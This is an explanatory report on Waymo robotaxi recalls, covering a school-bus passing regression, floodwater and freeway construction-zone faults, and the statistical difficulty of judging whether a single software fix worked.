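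For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the main benefit may be faster training. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026), an agent that practised more on useful scenarios reached a 99 per cent success rate in test scenarios a billion steps earlier than one that practised on random scenarios. Choosing scenarios this way cut training time by 77 per cent, but the other agent eventually reached the same success rate.

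### School buses and a fix that did not hold

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, points out that software fixes have not always solved problems with these taxis. The clearest example concerns school buses, which other drivers must not pass while the bus is flashing red lights and has its stop arm out.

Waymo described the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 then changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. As a result, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way and make it drive on. This is a regression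 fault, because an update to one part of the software made an existing feature dangerous.

The first case that Waymo linked to this fault happened on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritizes staying still for the bus over getting out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

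The software fault may not explain every case. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025), the city's school district had reported six cases since May. Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

In December 2025, KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quoted Waymo's safety chief as saying that the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. But on 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin while children were boarding. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly, then sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals.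 The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on.

The January failure looked the same from outside, but its immediate cause was a person's wrong answer. The November update may have corrected the original fault, but it could not prevent that kind of error. If a system asks a person for help when it predicts danger, the person's performance needs testing too, including how well they can see a bus's signals through the car's cameras.

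Waymo had also tested two of its cars with seven real buses in a four-hour session. The official who supplied the buses said that "another two or three violations" followed, according to a trade report in testimony to the Oregon Legislature.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the regulator found that most of the violations happened after November 2025. The failure recurred, but this does not show that the fix had no effect, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. Suppose there were 10 violations in the two months before the fix and 20 in the year after it. The rate would have fallen from 5 a month to 1.7. If all 20 had happened in the first four months, the rate would have stayed at 5 during those months. Waymo says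 it has received no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

### Flooded roads and closed freeways

For two other faults, Waymo first restricted where its cars could drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi drove into floodwater in San Antonio, and the current carried it into a creek. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) also reports that another empty taxi had to be pulled from high water in the city on 4 April.

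Waymo's software could detect standing water on a higher-speed road and slow down, but still drive into it. In its letter on the recall of 3,791 vehicles, NHTSA (2026) describes an interim remedy that tightened the weather limits on where the cars may operate and updated their maps. Waymo completed these changes on the day of the second San Antonio incident, while the final remedy was still under development. The letter and the news reports from May came too soon after the changes to show whether they worked.

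CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in June 2026 after several had driven past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed software to detect and avoid construction zones.

These restrictions work like a shield with a simple rule. They can prevent harm quickly, but a period without incidents is then weak evidence about the driving software. A car that stays off the freeway cannot enter a closed freeway construction zone, so Waymo will have to test the new software separately before lifting the restriction.

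### How much of this is reinforcement learning

The public documents do not show how much of Waymo's deployed system was trained by reinforcement learning. The school-bus filing describes changes to prediction and priorities but no training method. The remedies for the other two faults are operating limits, map changes and promised software. Bronstein and colleagues trained their planner by imitation learning and present it as a case study, not as the software in the taxis.

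Other companies use reinforcement learning in development. For example, *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports fewer collisions in simulation after fine-tuning a driving policy with reinforcement learning. The Waymo recalls are therefore evidence about how well fixes last in a deployed car, but not about retraining by reinforcement learning.

### Why crash rates cannot judge a single fix

NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) gives the company's figures of 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer with injured pedestrians than with human drivers. These crash rates cannot show whether a fix for the school-bus fault worked, because the fault caused no collisions.

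Even if every citation had been a crash, the fix's effect on the overall crash rate would have been hard to see. According to NHTSA, the cars drove about two million miles a week in autumn 2025. The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. Other software changes, new cities or different weather could easily have changed the crash rate by more than the fix would have. The November release also contained other improvements for school buses, so even if violations fell, it would be unclear which change was responsible.

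To judge the fix, Waymo would have to count every encounter with a signalling school bus and report how often its cars passed illegally under each software version. Citations alone are not enough, because they cover only violations that a camera or police officer catches. For almost two weeks during the gradual update in November, only some cars had the new software. Comparing them with the other cars in the same cities and at the same times of day would rule out many other explanations for any difference in illegal passing.

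Such a comparison needs many encounters if violations are rare. If the old software failed once in 1,000 encounters and the new version halved that rate, Waymo would need about 47,000 encounters with each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Running both versions on old encounters in simulation could provide evidence sooner, if the simulated bus and the remote worker's answers were realistic. Waymo would also have to check for new problems, such as cars blocking buses or emergency vehicles by staying stopped when they should move.
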